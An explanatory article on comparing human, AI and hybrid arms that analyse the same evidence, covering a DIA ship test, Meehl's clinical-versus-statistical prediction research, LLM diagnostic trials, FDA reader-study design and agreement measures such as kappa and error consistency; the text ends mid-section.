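# Comparing human, AI and hybrid analyses of the same evidence, and explaining why they differ

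## Three ways to analyse the same evidence

A radiologist and a computer program can analyse the same scan, a judge and a risk formula the same case file, and an intelligence analyst and a language model the same reports. They often reach different conclusions, and a person who has seen the software's answer may reach a third. Researchers in medicine, psychology, law and intelligence study these differences by giving identical evidence to people alone, to an AI system alone, and to people working with AI. Before AI existed, sociologists in the 1920s were already comparing expert judgement with simple formulas.

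In early 2020 the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which analyses foreign militaries, ran a small test that had most of the parts of such a comparison. It asked human analysts and a machine-learning system whether a particular ship was in US waters. Terry Busch, technical director of the agency's new database programme, MARS, described the outcome in a webinar that April. Nextgov's *Artificial Intelligence Outperforms Human Analysts In This Key Area* (2020) reports that the four analysts came up with four methods and the machine with two, and that all of them put the ship in the United States.

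The experimenters then removed the feed from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which tracks ships worldwide. The analysts and the machine had the same remaining evidence, mostly social media and other open reports that mentioned the ship. The machine's confidence fell more than the analysts' did, though Busch added that it still rated its answer as probably right.

This is thin evidence. The result was preliminary, and Busch gave no confidence figures. No paper or technical report on the test appears to be public, only press accounts of one webinar, and those do not quite match. Katie Malone of the trade outlet MeriTalk described the test as something the programme planned to do, while Nextgov reported a finding. MARS was still an "experimental research demonstration" that November, according to *Defense Intelligence* (2020), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. Busch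 also credited the caution to "the machine, and those responsible for doing the machine learning", so the system's builders may have influenced its confidence.

### The arms, and what to score them against

Each condition in a comparison like this is called an arm. In the human-alone arm, people reach a conclusion without AI. In the AI-alone arm, an AI system reaches one with no human judgement on the case, although people built the system and chose its data. In the hybrid arm, people work with the AI. The DIA test had a human-alone arm and something close to an AI-alone arm. It had no hybrid arm, so it did not test the way the agency later worked. By September 2026, the agency was using commercial AI tools to support rather than replace its analysts, according to War Room (2026), a US Army War College podcast that interviewed the agency's chief AI officer.

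"Hybrid" covers arrangements that work very differently. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort them by what would happen if the person did nothing. In some, no decision is made until a person acts. In others, the system decides by default and a person can intervene, so the hybrid and AI-alone results can differ only in the cases where someone did. The first kind leaves more room for the person's own view, unless they approve every time.

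Baum and Laux also ask whether the person could have formed the same judgement without the machine. A judge who weighs a risk score alongside the rest of the file could have, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality overlay could not. A surgeon working without the overlay is doing a somewhat different task, so the human-alone arm of a comparison no longer isolates what the machine added.

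To judge how well any arm did, researchers need a reference standard to score its conclusions against, such as a biopsy result, a later event or an expert panel's verdict. In the ship test, the AIS feed could have served as the standard once the experimenters had removed it from the evidence, since Busch described it as showing exactly where a ship is. Neither press account reports that anyone scored the answers against it.

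### Conclusion, confidence and reasoning

A divergence is a difference between two arms on the same evidence. The most obvious kind is in the conclusion, such as when one arm places the ship in US waters and another places it elsewhere. The DIA test produced no divergence of that kind. The analysts and the machine gave the same answer, but their confidence in it differed after the feed stopped. The test also produced a divergence in reasoning, because several methods led to the same answer.

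Intelligence Community Directive 203 already requires US intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate what the sources contain from what the analyst assumes or judges, and explain where the uncertainty comes from. *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards* (2019) proposes the same discipline for AI products, with a template sentence that states how probable an event is, names the sources, and gives a separate percentage for confidence in the judgement. Probability and confidence are different because an analyst can put an event at 60% after exhaustive work or after very little. Busch's published remarks leave it unclear whether the machine lowered the probability or the confidence.

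When analysts reach the same answer by different reasoning, the difference is easy to miss, but it starts to matter when the evidence changes. Suppose one analyst had located the ship from AIS and another from dockside photographs. If somebody then switched off the AIS feed, only the analyst with the photographs would still have evidence of where the ship was.

None of these differences is in itself an error. If one arm answers yes and the other no, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement does not identify which. Differences in confidence are harder to judge, and one ship is too little evidence for the Nextgov headline's claim that AI "outperforms" analysts. In an invented example, the analysts stay 90% confident without AIS that the ship was in US waters, while the machine drops to 70%. If the ship was there, the analysts did better, because they put more confidence in something true.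 The Brier score, a common measure, squares the gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. The analysts get 0.01 and the machine gets 0.09.

If evidence this thin points to the right answer only seven times in ten, the analysts would average 0.25 and the machine 0.21 over many such ships, and caution would do better. Which side scores better with the same pair of responses therefore depends on how reliable the leftover evidence is in general, which can't be determined from a single case.

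Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems. Six methods reached the same answer in the ship test, but in the second phase everyone was reading the same reports. If those reports all repeated one mistaken account, every method would produce the same error. Training can also produce agreement, because a system that learns from analysts' past judgements will tend to copy their mistakes and then appear to confirm them. Busch gave a similar warning, saying that the agency had seen confirmation bias in big data and had watched a machine "retrain itself to error".

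### Meehl's question

Psychologists had been arguing about a two-arm version of this comparison for decades. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, asked who predicts better from a fixed body of data about a person. He compared experts, who combine the facts in their heads (the clinical method), with formulas, which combine them by rule (the statistical method). As Recht (2025) points out in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Meehl limited the comparison to questions with a short list of possible outcomes, such as whether a parolee will reoffend. He thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

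The earliest study in the book dated from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of a large group of Illinois prisoners, such as age, type of offence and previous record, and counted how many were favourable. By Recht's account, the count was right about 51% of the men it marked as likely to violate parole, while two prison psychiatrists were right about 30% and 51% of theirs. For the men marked as safe, the count was right 86% of the time and the psychiatrists 85% and 80%. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) gives a slightly different account, in which three psychiatrists were slightly more accurate than the count at predicting successes and much less accurate at predicting failures. It also reports that the psychiatrists were undecided about a sizable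 share of the men, while the count produced a prediction for everyone.

Other early studies gave the experts an advantage. In one from 1943, college counsellors predicted freshmen's grades from aptitude tests, school records, personality and interest inventories, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview. An equation used only one aptitude score and the high-school record. The counsellors were about as accurate as the equation for women and less accurate for men. A 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia used ratings by the therapy staff as its reference standard, and Grove and Meehl suspect these were biased towards the psychiatrists' own forecasts. A 30-item scale still identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, against 52% for the psychiatrists.

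About 20 studies had compared experts with formulas by 1954, and on Grove and Meehl's reading, the formula did at least as well as the expert in every one. They later counted 136 studies. The formula was clearly ahead in 64, the two were about level in 64, and the clinicians were clearly ahead in 8, where a clear lead meant a gap of roughly 60% correct against 50%. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula had and more. The eight studies that favoured clinicians did not all come from one field or profession. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full version of this meta-analysis, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. A 2006 meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered 48 predictions. According to Recht, 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% were level and 10% favoured the clinician.

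Recht thinks a crude tally does so well against trained people because the scoring nearly guarantees it. Among people whose recorded data are identical, let *q* be the share who go on to reoffend. Anyone working only from those data has to give everyone in the group the same forecast, *p*. The group's average Brier score is then *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The best possible forecast is therefore a statistic, the group's rate of reoffending. Other ways of scoring change the formula, but the best forecast still depends only on *q*. So once both sides agree to judge by averages, an expert with the same data can match a table of these best forecasts but cannot beat it.

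The derivation shows a bit less than Recht's phrase "almost by definition" suggests. It proves that the ideal rule is statistical, but a rule built from too few past cases, or from a population that has since changed, may not beat a particular doctor. Recht concedes much of this, and notes that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades even though they lose accuracy within years.

The derivation also assumes that the expert has only the recorded data. Meehl's own example of what a table can miss is a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Someone who knows about the leg will rightly ignore the table. Meehl accepted this, and answered that researchers should then record when experts declare a case exceptional and check how often they are right.

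Newer medical evidence is more favourable to the experts. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (2024), a systematic review of 41 studies, compared clinicians with statistical models at predicting patients' outcomes. One measure was discrimination, which is how often a patient who goes on to have the outcome gets a higher risk estimate than one who does not. Chance would give 0.5. The models had a median of 0.73 and the clinicians 0.71. Of 124 comparisons, 58 showed no significant difference, 31 favoured the models and 35 favoured the clinicians. The models did better on calibration, which is whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, but only four studies compared it. Nearly all of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias, so the review does not overturn Meehl's findings. It suggests that people may be worse at setting their confidence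 than at telling high-risk cases from low-risk ones, and the ship test offers limited support for the same conclusion.

### The third arm

Grove and Meehl rejected the standard reply clinicians gave Meehl, that the two methods complement each other and clinicians use both. They objected that this leaves open the practical question of how to turn one set of facts about one person into one prediction. If the formula favours releasing a prisoner and the psychiatrist opposes it, the parole board cannot follow both.

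"Using both" has become a definite procedure in which software gives a recommendation to a doctor, judge or analyst, who reads it and then decides. Researchers can test this procedure like any other. The final answer may differ from both the person's unaided answer and the machine's, and it need not fall between them. On average, human-AI teams have done worse than the better of their two members working alone. A study with only Meehl's two arms would not detect any of this, so researchers have to run and score the hybrid arm separately.

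If DIA repeated the ship test properly, with several hundred ships, a hybrid arm and a port record for each vessel, it would first need to establish whether the arms differ by more than the analysts differ among themselves. It would then need to know on which ships they differ, because a gap confined to vessels with no AIS signal calls for a different response from one spread evenly over the fleet. It would also want to know whether the analysts had a source the machine lacked, weighed the same source differently, or were just slow to give up a conclusion they had already reached. Finally, it would need a way to decide which arm to believe about the next ship when there is no AIS signal and no port record has come in.

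## Setting up a fair comparison

Two arms of a study may reach different conclusions because people and machines handle evidence differently, or because of how the researchers set up the test. A false divergence is a difference caused by the set-up that would disappear if the arms faced the same task under the same conditions. False divergences could easily arise in medical research. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, cite systematic reviews that found few comparable tests of clinicians and AI on medical images, and major weaknesses in the design and reporting of studies comparing the two.

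### What each arm receives

Trials of diagnosis often use vignettes, short written descriptions of a case. Even when the doctors and the software get the same vignette, the software may have more evidence, because the case and its answer may have been in its training data. If so, its score partly reflects memory, and its lead over the doctors could vanish on new patients. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, avoided this in their trial of the chatbot GPT-4 by using cases that had never been public. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, used unpublished admission records from their own hospital.

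Hospital records carry a different risk, because a doctor has already worked on the case. Yu and colleagues deleted the admitting, imaging and pathology diagnoses and kept the descriptive findings, which removed the stated answer but perhaps not every trace of it. A doctor who suspects a rare blood disease orders particular tests and records particular findings, so a model that uses the notes gets some help from the doctor's judgement. The models tended to do well on the patients whom the admitting doctors had diagnosed well. This could be because those cases were easy, because the doctors wrote the notes with the right disease in mind, or both.

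Sometimes the doctors have a clue that the models lack. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave orthopaedic doctors 40 cases, all of rare diseases. As they worked through the set, the doctors could soon guess that every disease was rare and start looking for unusual diagnoses. The models received each case in a fresh session, so they didn't have that hint.

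The outside help doctors are allowed to use also affects the comparison. Goh and colleagues let the doctors in both groups use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested a voice-based assistant and told doctors to use no other aids, whether or not they had the assistant. This isolates the assistant's effect, as the researchers intended, but probably overstates the benefit to a doctor who would otherwise have looked something up.

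### Which people, and which AI

In the study by Li and colleagues, intermediate doctors working alone diagnosed 42% of the cases correctly, and senior doctors 59%. Three of the four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT-5.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) reached 90%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 67.5%. The gap between doctors and AI on these 40 cases ranges from about 9 to 48 percentage points, depending on which doctors and which model are compared.

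The sensible human comparison group is the people who would otherwise do the job. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on testing radiology software, recommends readers who represent the device's intended users, and warns that a few readers from one clinic may not be representative. For software meant to act as a second reader, it accepts a pair of clinicians as the comparison. A panel does not necessarily do better than its average member. Li's senior doctors were right by majority on 23 of the 40 cases (57.5%), which is almost exactly the average senior doctor's score. A panel that discussed the cases might have done better.

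Comparing the AI with "the best expert" is only fair if the researchers choose the expert beforehand. Suppose 42 doctors all have a true accuracy of 60%. On 40 cases their scores would vary by luck, with a standard deviation of about 8 points, and the luckiest would probably get around 77%. A study that picked that doctor afterwards would overstate the doctor's true accuracy by about 17 points.

The same thing can happen with software. Li and colleagues tried four models, chose one of the three that tied for first, and then had doctors use its answers on the same 40 cases. The model's 90% may be slightly inflated as a result. It would be cleaner to choose the model using one set of cases and test it on another.

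Model outputs also vary from run to run. Yu and colleagues asked seven models for their ten likeliest diagnoses, five times per patient. GPT-4o's lists scored only 0.152 on a measure of overlap where 1 means identical. With a single run per case, as in Li and colleagues' study, chance could decide a close comparison. To avoid drawing conclusions about AI from one unrepresentative run of an unspecified version, a study needs to fix and report the exact model version, prompt and settings, and run each case several times.

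### Who answers first

A hybrid arm must be defined just as precisely. The doctor can react to the AI's answer, answer first and then see the AI's, or have the AI available throughout. The AI can also do most of the work under light supervision, and one trial of reproducibility checks in social science ran AI-assisted and AI-led teams as separate arms. If researchers test only the lightly supervised version and give people a minute to approve each answer, the hybrid and AI-alone results will be nearly the same, but that won't show that people have nothing to add.

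Whatever the arrangement, researchers who want to know what the AI changed in a particular case need to record the person's own answer before the AI's answer appears. Yu and colleagues did this with 28 doctors, who each diagnosed five cases online. For each case, the doctor entered a diagnosis after reading the record, again after seeing the model's ten suggestions, and a third time after seeing the model's reasoning. The system did not let doctors return to an earlier page. The researchers could not have told from the final diagnosis alone whether a doctor had agreed with the model all along or had just changed their mind.

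Cusacovich and colleagues generated AI suggestions for every consultation but showed them to doctors in only some. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time if the doctor could see it and 39% of the time if not. Doctors who could not see it presumably reached the same wrong diagnosis because the same symptoms misled them. Displaying the suggestion therefore accounts for at most about 17 of the 56 percentage points, and even that difference could be due to chance (*P* = .09).

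Writing down an answer first may make people more reluctant to abandon it. A human-first study can't replace a study of doctors who consult the AI from the start. Random assignment to separate groups, as in Goh's trial, avoids this problem, but it shows only the average difference between groups, not the cases on which a doctor changed their answer.

The AI should not receive the person's answer either. If it does, the AI-alone arm is no longer independent, and the two may agree because the AI is repeating what the person said. This is a practical concern with chatbots because people naturally tell them what they think. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of joint diagnosis, found that the clinician's answer influenced the AI's. The person's opinion can also reach the AI through the questions they ask. Cusacovich's assistant worked only from the live conversation between the doctor and a simulated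 patient. This is more realistic than a vignette, but a doctor who suspects a blood clot asks about leg swelling, and those questions become part of the AI's evidence. Even the suggestions that stayed hidden depended on what the doctor chose to ask.

### Scoring without knowing whose answer it is

A grader who knows which answers came from a machine may mark them more harshly or more generously. Goh and colleagues mixed the model's answers with the doctors' and had two graders score each one without knowing which group it came from. Where their scores differed by more than 10%, the graders met and tried to agree. Even without labels, graders can often recognise a chatbot's prose. Li and colleagues hid the model's name and each doctor's identity and seniority from the graders, but these steps alone do not conceal whether a doctor or a model wrote an answer.

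The marking scheme can create a difference by itself. Yu and colleagues counted a model as correct if the right disease appeared anywhere among its ten suggestions, and the best model did so for 70% of patients. Comparing that figure with a doctor's success rate with one diagnosis would be unfair. Li's graders required a specific disease name, so they marked plain "dystonia" wrong when the answer was "primary hereditary dystonia". This rule penalises whichever arm tends to give less specific answers, even if those answers would lead to the same next test for the patient.

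Some tasks have no single correct answer. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* was a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients with or without GPT-4. It used scoring rubrics that experts had developed through a Delphi process, a structured way of reaching consensus over several rounds. In any field, researchers should settle the scoring scheme before they see results. Otherwise they can adjust it, perhaps without noticing, in a way that favors one arm.

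### Reader studies for medical imaging

The most established design for these comparisons is radiology's multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several readers interpret the same set of scans with and without the software. In the fully crossed version, every reader reads every case in both conditions, so an unusually good reader or an easy scan cannot favour either condition. The analysis has to allow for variation among readers and among cases, because ten readers interpreting the same 200 scans do not produce 2,000 independent observations.

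The 2022 guidance, which FDA lists as final, recommends this design for software that marks possible abnormalities on a scan. It does not cover software that offers a diagnosis or sorts patients by urgency. The guidance is not binding, but an underlying regulation requires makers of one class of these products to show that the device improves readers' performance.

FDA asks manufacturers to fix the hypothesis, success criteria, scoring and statistical analysis in advance. The control is normally the same readers working without the device. The clinicians who establish the correct answers should not also be readers in the study. FDA recommends reporting sensitivity (the share of diseased patients whom readers flag), specificity (the share of healthy patients whom they clear) and a summary of the ROC curve, which plots the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity as readers become more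 or less willing to call a scan abnormal. The area under that curve measures how well readers distinguish diseased patients from healthy ones.

The readings can be ordered in two main ways. In a sequential study, each reader interprets a scan alone and then immediately again with the software's marks. This suits software intended as a second check, but the aided reading also gets extra time, and a reader who expects help may be careless the first time. To discourage carelessness, FDA suggests giving some randomly chosen scans no aided reading. The reader learns whether a scan is one of these only after committing to an answer.

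A cross-over study suits software that is available throughout a reading. The researchers split the scans into sets A and B. In the first session, a reader interprets A alone and B with the software. In the second, the reader interprets A with the software and B alone. The FDA recommends a washout period of at least four weeks between sessions to let readers forget the images.

The swap cancels the effects of each session, such as tiredness or practice. Let *a* and *b* be a reader's unaided scores on sets A and B before session effects, *d* the software's true benefit, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ the session effects. The two aided scores are *b* + *d* + *s*₁ and *a* + *d* + *s*₂, and the unaided ones are *a* + *s*₁ and *b* + *s*₂. Subtracting the unaided total from the aided total leaves 2*d*. If every reader instead does all the scans alone and then all of them with help, the measured benefit is *d*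 + (*s*₂ − *s*₁), and nobody can separate the software's effect from the difference between sessions. The swap still depends on readers forgetting what they saw in the first session. A reader who remembers the software's marks on set B will do better on B unaided, and the study will understate the benefit.

Reader studies often include far more disease than a clinic would see, because collecting enough cancers from ordinary screening takes too long. Readers who notice may start calling more scans abnormal. The higher share of disease also changes how often a positive reading is correct. If readers flag 90% of cancers and clear 90% of healthy patients, 90% of their positive readings are right when half the patients have cancer, but only about 4% are right when one in 200 does. The FDA permits this enrichment, including with difficult cases, but advises against choosing cases by how well the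 software does on them. It also discourages reusing test cases, since developers can gradually tune a product to them.

A companion FDA guidance covers the standalone test, which is the AI-alone arm. This test compares the software's marks with the known location of the abnormality, for example by measuring how much the two areas overlap. A reader study may score a different decision, such as whether to recall the patient, so the software's sensitivity and the readers' sensitivity may not be comparable. The reader study also only has to show that the device improves readers' performance, so a product could meet the requirement even if readers using the software did worse than the software alone.

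FDA is still developing its requirements for newer kinds of AI. In August, it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots (FDA, 2026). *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the discussion paper poses 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* reports that FDA's paper proposes assessing a device's competence through benchmarks and clinical confirmation.

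*美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026) reports that FDA issued a final order in September that keeps four types of existing radiology AI software under premarket review and denies the Australian company Harrison.ai a partial exemption. Manufacturers must decide whether each modification needs a new submission, and hospitals need to check that they are running the version FDA cleared.

### Goh's three-way comparison

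Goh and colleagues ran their trial in late 2023, with a version of GPT-4 that is long out of date. The trial is still useful because it had all three arms and its result surprised the researchers. They recruited 50 US doctors, 26 fully qualified and 24 still in training, and randomly gave half of them GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. The doctors had an hour to complete up to six cases based on real patients. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. In the AI-alone arm, a researcher gave GPT-4 the same cases and questions with a standard prompt, in three separate sessions.

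The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it. The estimated difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, this makes a large benefit unlikely but leaves room for a modest one, so it does not show that the two groups were equivalent. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%. The estimated gap between it and the control group was 16 points, with an interval from 2 to 30. (The raw medians differ by 18; the 16 comes from a statistical model that allows for repeated answers by the same participant.)

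The trial cannot show whether the doctors had the right answers on screen and ignored them, because the two arms that used GPT-4 used it differently. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts and included the full set of questions. The doctors received no training in prompting and could use the chatbot as much or as little as they liked, so some may never have obtained an answer as good as the researchers'. Separating poor prompting from poor use of good answers would have required another arm, in which doctors saw the output of the researchers' prompt. The trial did not test any of the explanations the researchers offered.

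The score also measured more than diagnosis. A correct final diagnosis earned two points, while listing findings for and against the three candidate diagnoses could earn up to twelve. A chatbot can fill in every box thoroughly in seconds, but a doctor with an hour for six cases may leave out something obvious. Part of the 16 points may therefore reflect how complete the written answers were.

In the AI-alone arm, a single model attempted each of six cases three times, and this small sample helps explain the wide interval. The arm also relied on clinicians, who had already interviewed and examined the patients and chosen what to write down. The result supports a narrower claim, that GPT-4 with a carefully written prompt scored better than these doctors at reasoning on paper from evidence that someone else had collected. Goh and colleagues warned against taking it as a case for AI diagnosis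 without a doctor's oversight.

### What later trials found

Later trials have found more favorable results for the hybrid arm, though their comparisons also have weaknesses. In Yu's study, which used OpenAI's o1 model, less experienced doctors improved after seeing the model's suggestions, while blood specialists showed no significant gain. When the model's list left out the right disease, doctors often failed to improve and sometimes did worse.

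Cusacovich and colleagues tested an AI assistant in simulated consultations rather than written vignettes. Thirteen family doctors held 260 consultations, and the researchers randomly assigned which ones would use the assistant, which was built on GPT-4o. After statistical adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it. The doctor's first choice was correct in 57% with the assistant and 48% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases. One researcher works for the company that makes the assistant, but the graders did not know which consultations had used it.

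Li and colleagues reported the largest gains. With the chosen model's suggestions, intermediate doctors went from 42% to 69% and senior doctors from 59% to 83%. But the doctors did both rounds on the same day, always in the same order, and no control group reviewed the cases twice without the suggestions. In the notation above, these gains are *d* + (*s*₂ − *s*₁), and Li and colleagues flag memory of the cases as a possible bias.

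Even so, the study nearly supplies the arm missing from Goh's trial. The researchers wrote the prompt and showed every doctor the same output, so the doctors' skill at prompting could not have affected the results. Both groups still scored below the 90% that the model achieved alone. The second look is unlikely to explain the shortfall, since extra time with a case should have raised the doctors' scores.

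## Measuring disagreement and finding where it lies

Accuracy scores alone do not show how often two arms disagree. Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 scans for one disease and gets 800 right, and an AI system gets 850 of the same scans right. If the AI is wrong only on scans that the radiologist also gets wrong, they disagree on 50 scans. If they are never wrong on the same scan, they disagree on 350. Researchers have to compare the answers case by case to find the actual number.

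In this invented example, both are wrong on 60 scans, and the other counts follow.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 710 | 90 | 800 |
| Human wrong | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The discordant cases are the 230 scans on which only one of them is right. Because the question is yes or no, they always give the same answer when both are wrong.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

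Raw agreement is the share of cases on which both arms give the same answer, here (710 + 60) / 1,000, or 77%. It can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Two readers who answer "no disease" for almost every scan will agree almost every time, even if they never identify the same patient as having the disease.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement that chance would produce, then

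κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

For yes-or-no answers, *p*ₑ = *ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*), where *h* and *a* are the shares of scans for which the human and the AI answer yes. Suppose 200 of the scans show disease, the human answers yes for 280, and the AI answers yes for 250. Chance agreement is then 0.28 × 0.25 + 0.72 × 0.75, or 61%, and kappa is 0.16 / 0.39, or about 0.41.

Kappa can be low for rare findings even when readers agree on most cases. If two readers each say yes to half the scans and agree on 95% of them, kappa is 0.90. If each says yes to only 5% and they agree on 95%, kappa is 0.47. A lower kappa for a rare disease than for a common one does not necessarily mean that readers find the rare disease harder to identify, so it helps to publish the full table of counts alongside kappa.

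### Failing on the same cases

Two accurate readers will agree often simply because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure that removes this effect, called error consistency. It is kappa applied to whether each arm was right or wrong, whatever the answer was. Chance agreement now depends on the two accuracies:

*p*ₑ = 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71.

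Observed agreement is still 77%, so error consistency is 0.06 / 0.29, or about 0.21. The human and the AI fail on the same scans somewhat more often than they would at these accuracies if their errors were unrelated.

Geirhos and his co-authors used the measure on ten people and a set of convolutional neural networks, the standard image-recognition systems of the time. In one experiment, the pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Each person saw a picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. Error consistency between people averaged 0.33. It was only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network, but 0.71 between ResNet-50 and a network designed to resemble the brain. The networks tended to get the same pictures wrong, and these bore little relation to the ones people got wrong.

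Some newer systems make errors more like people's. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on recognising objects from their silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of the 34 shared errors with people to the same extent that people shared them with one another. The test had only 80 silhouettes, so the ranking of individual models is uncertain.

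A low score can also be a side effect of high accuracy. In the 1,000-scan example, error consistency could range only from −0.21 to 0.83, because the two error totals limit how much the errors can overlap. If the AI were right on 98% of scans, the maximum would be about 0.15, even if all its errors were also human errors. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, warn that this can make a model seem less human simply because it is better at the task. Athreya and Malladi argue that their result is not an artefact of this limit, but most of their models were more accurate than people, so the limit probably explains part of the gap.

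Klein and colleagues also offer a more intuitive way to read kappa, as a rate of copying. When two arms are equally accurate, a kappa of 0.21 is what would result if one copied the other's result on 21% of cases and was independent on the rest. When their accuracies differ, this percentage needs a correction, which in the example changes it to 19% if the AI copies the human and 24% if the human copies the AI.

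They recommend bootstrapping to find how uncertain the score is. The researcher draws 1,000 cases at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculates kappa. After this has been done thousands of times, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. In the example, it would run from roughly 0.13 to 0.28. With only 40 cases, as in the study of rare orthopaedic diseases by Li and colleagues, the same kappa would have an interval of roughly −0.15 to 0.57, too wide to be much use. Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 trials per arm, and tasks on which accuracy is around 75% and no higher than 90%. When they reanalysed an earlier comparison of people with 52 networks, the gap between people and machines remained, but many of the differences between networks did not.

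Two arms can get a clearly positive score without reasoning alike, because some cases are harder for both. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 scans are hard, and the human gets 110 of these wrong and the AI 100. Of the 800 easy scans, the human gets 90 wrong and the AI 50. If their errors were independent within each group, both would be wrong on about 55 hard scans and 6 easy ones. The total of 61 is almost exactly the 60 in the example, so differences in difficulty could explain the whole kappa of 0.21. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which all 32 models disagreed with the human reference on the same 38 items in one set of language tasks. Independent errors would have produced far fewer than one such item. It notes that variation in difficulty could also cause this.

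Error consistency also does not account for which wrong answer each arm gave. This makes no difference for yes-or-no questions, but two doctors who both miss a rare disease may give different wrong diagnoses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models and found that when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Pairs of more accurate models did so more often. If the example allowed more than two answers, some of the 60 shared failures would show up as disagreements, which would warn a reviewer that something was wrong.

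### Which arm is ahead, and what a hybrid could gain

McNemar's test checks whether the difference in accuracy between two arms could be due to chance. It uses only the discordant cases, since the others count equally for both arms. If *b* is the number that only the AI got right and *c* the number that only the human got right, the test statistic is

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (140 − 90)² / 230 ≈ 10.9.

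The AI was 5 percentage points more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 8. A difference this large would occur in about 1 in 1,000 studies if the two were equally accurate.

The test does not measure how much the arms disagree. If each arm had been the only one right on 115 scans, χ² would be zero, even though the arms would disagree on 230. *Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs* reports a similar result. It ran a tuberculosis detector on digital chest X-rays and on smartphone photos of the same X-rays, then applied the test to the detector's answers to see whether one format produced more positives. The difference was not significant (*P* = .58). The detector still gave different answers for about one pair in ten, but the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

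A hybrid that chooses between the two answers can get at most 94% of the scans right. Reaching that limit would require choosing correctly in every discordant case, which gives 710 + 140 + 90 correct scans. Both answers are wrong for the remaining 60.

A more realistic hybrid keeps every answer the human and the AI share and tries to resolve the rest. The shared answers are right for 710 scans, so to beat the AI's 850, the hybrid must correctly resolve more than 140 of the 230 disagreements, or about 61%. Always choosing the AI's answer resolves exactly 140 correctly. Tossing a coin resolves about 115 correctly, for an overall accuracy of 82.5%, which is better than the human but worse than the AI. To beat the AI, the hybrid has to gain more of the human's 90 correct answers than it loses of the AI's 140.

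In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a hybrid of this kind, in which a second person settles each disagreement. They applied it to six existing datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. In all six, the hybrid was 2 to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people, and it needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But the AI alone was more accurate than the hybrid in every dataset.

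The 1,000 scans help explain why. The first radiologist was right on only 39% of the discordant cases, and a second with similar training will tend to make similar mistakes. Even a second radiologist who is right on 80% of scans overall may therefore fall short of the 61% needed on these cases. Suppose the second radiologist's result is in effect copied from the first's in a share *k* of cases and is independent in the rest. The tie-break is then right in 0.39*k* + 0.80(1 − *k*) of the discordant cases, which is below 61% when *k* is more than about 0.47. Berger and colleagues found that people's decisions were more closely correlated with other people's than with the machine's in five of the six datasets.

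### Comparing probabilities

Many systems give a probability, and people can too. Turning 51% and 99% into the same "yes" discards a difference that may matter to whoever acts on the answer.

To check calibration, researchers group the cases by stated probability and compare each group's average with how often the disease was present. If the human gives 100 scans about a 90% chance of disease and 70 of those patients have it, the gap is 20 points. If the AI does the same and 85 have it, the gap is 5. Expected calibration error combines the groups:

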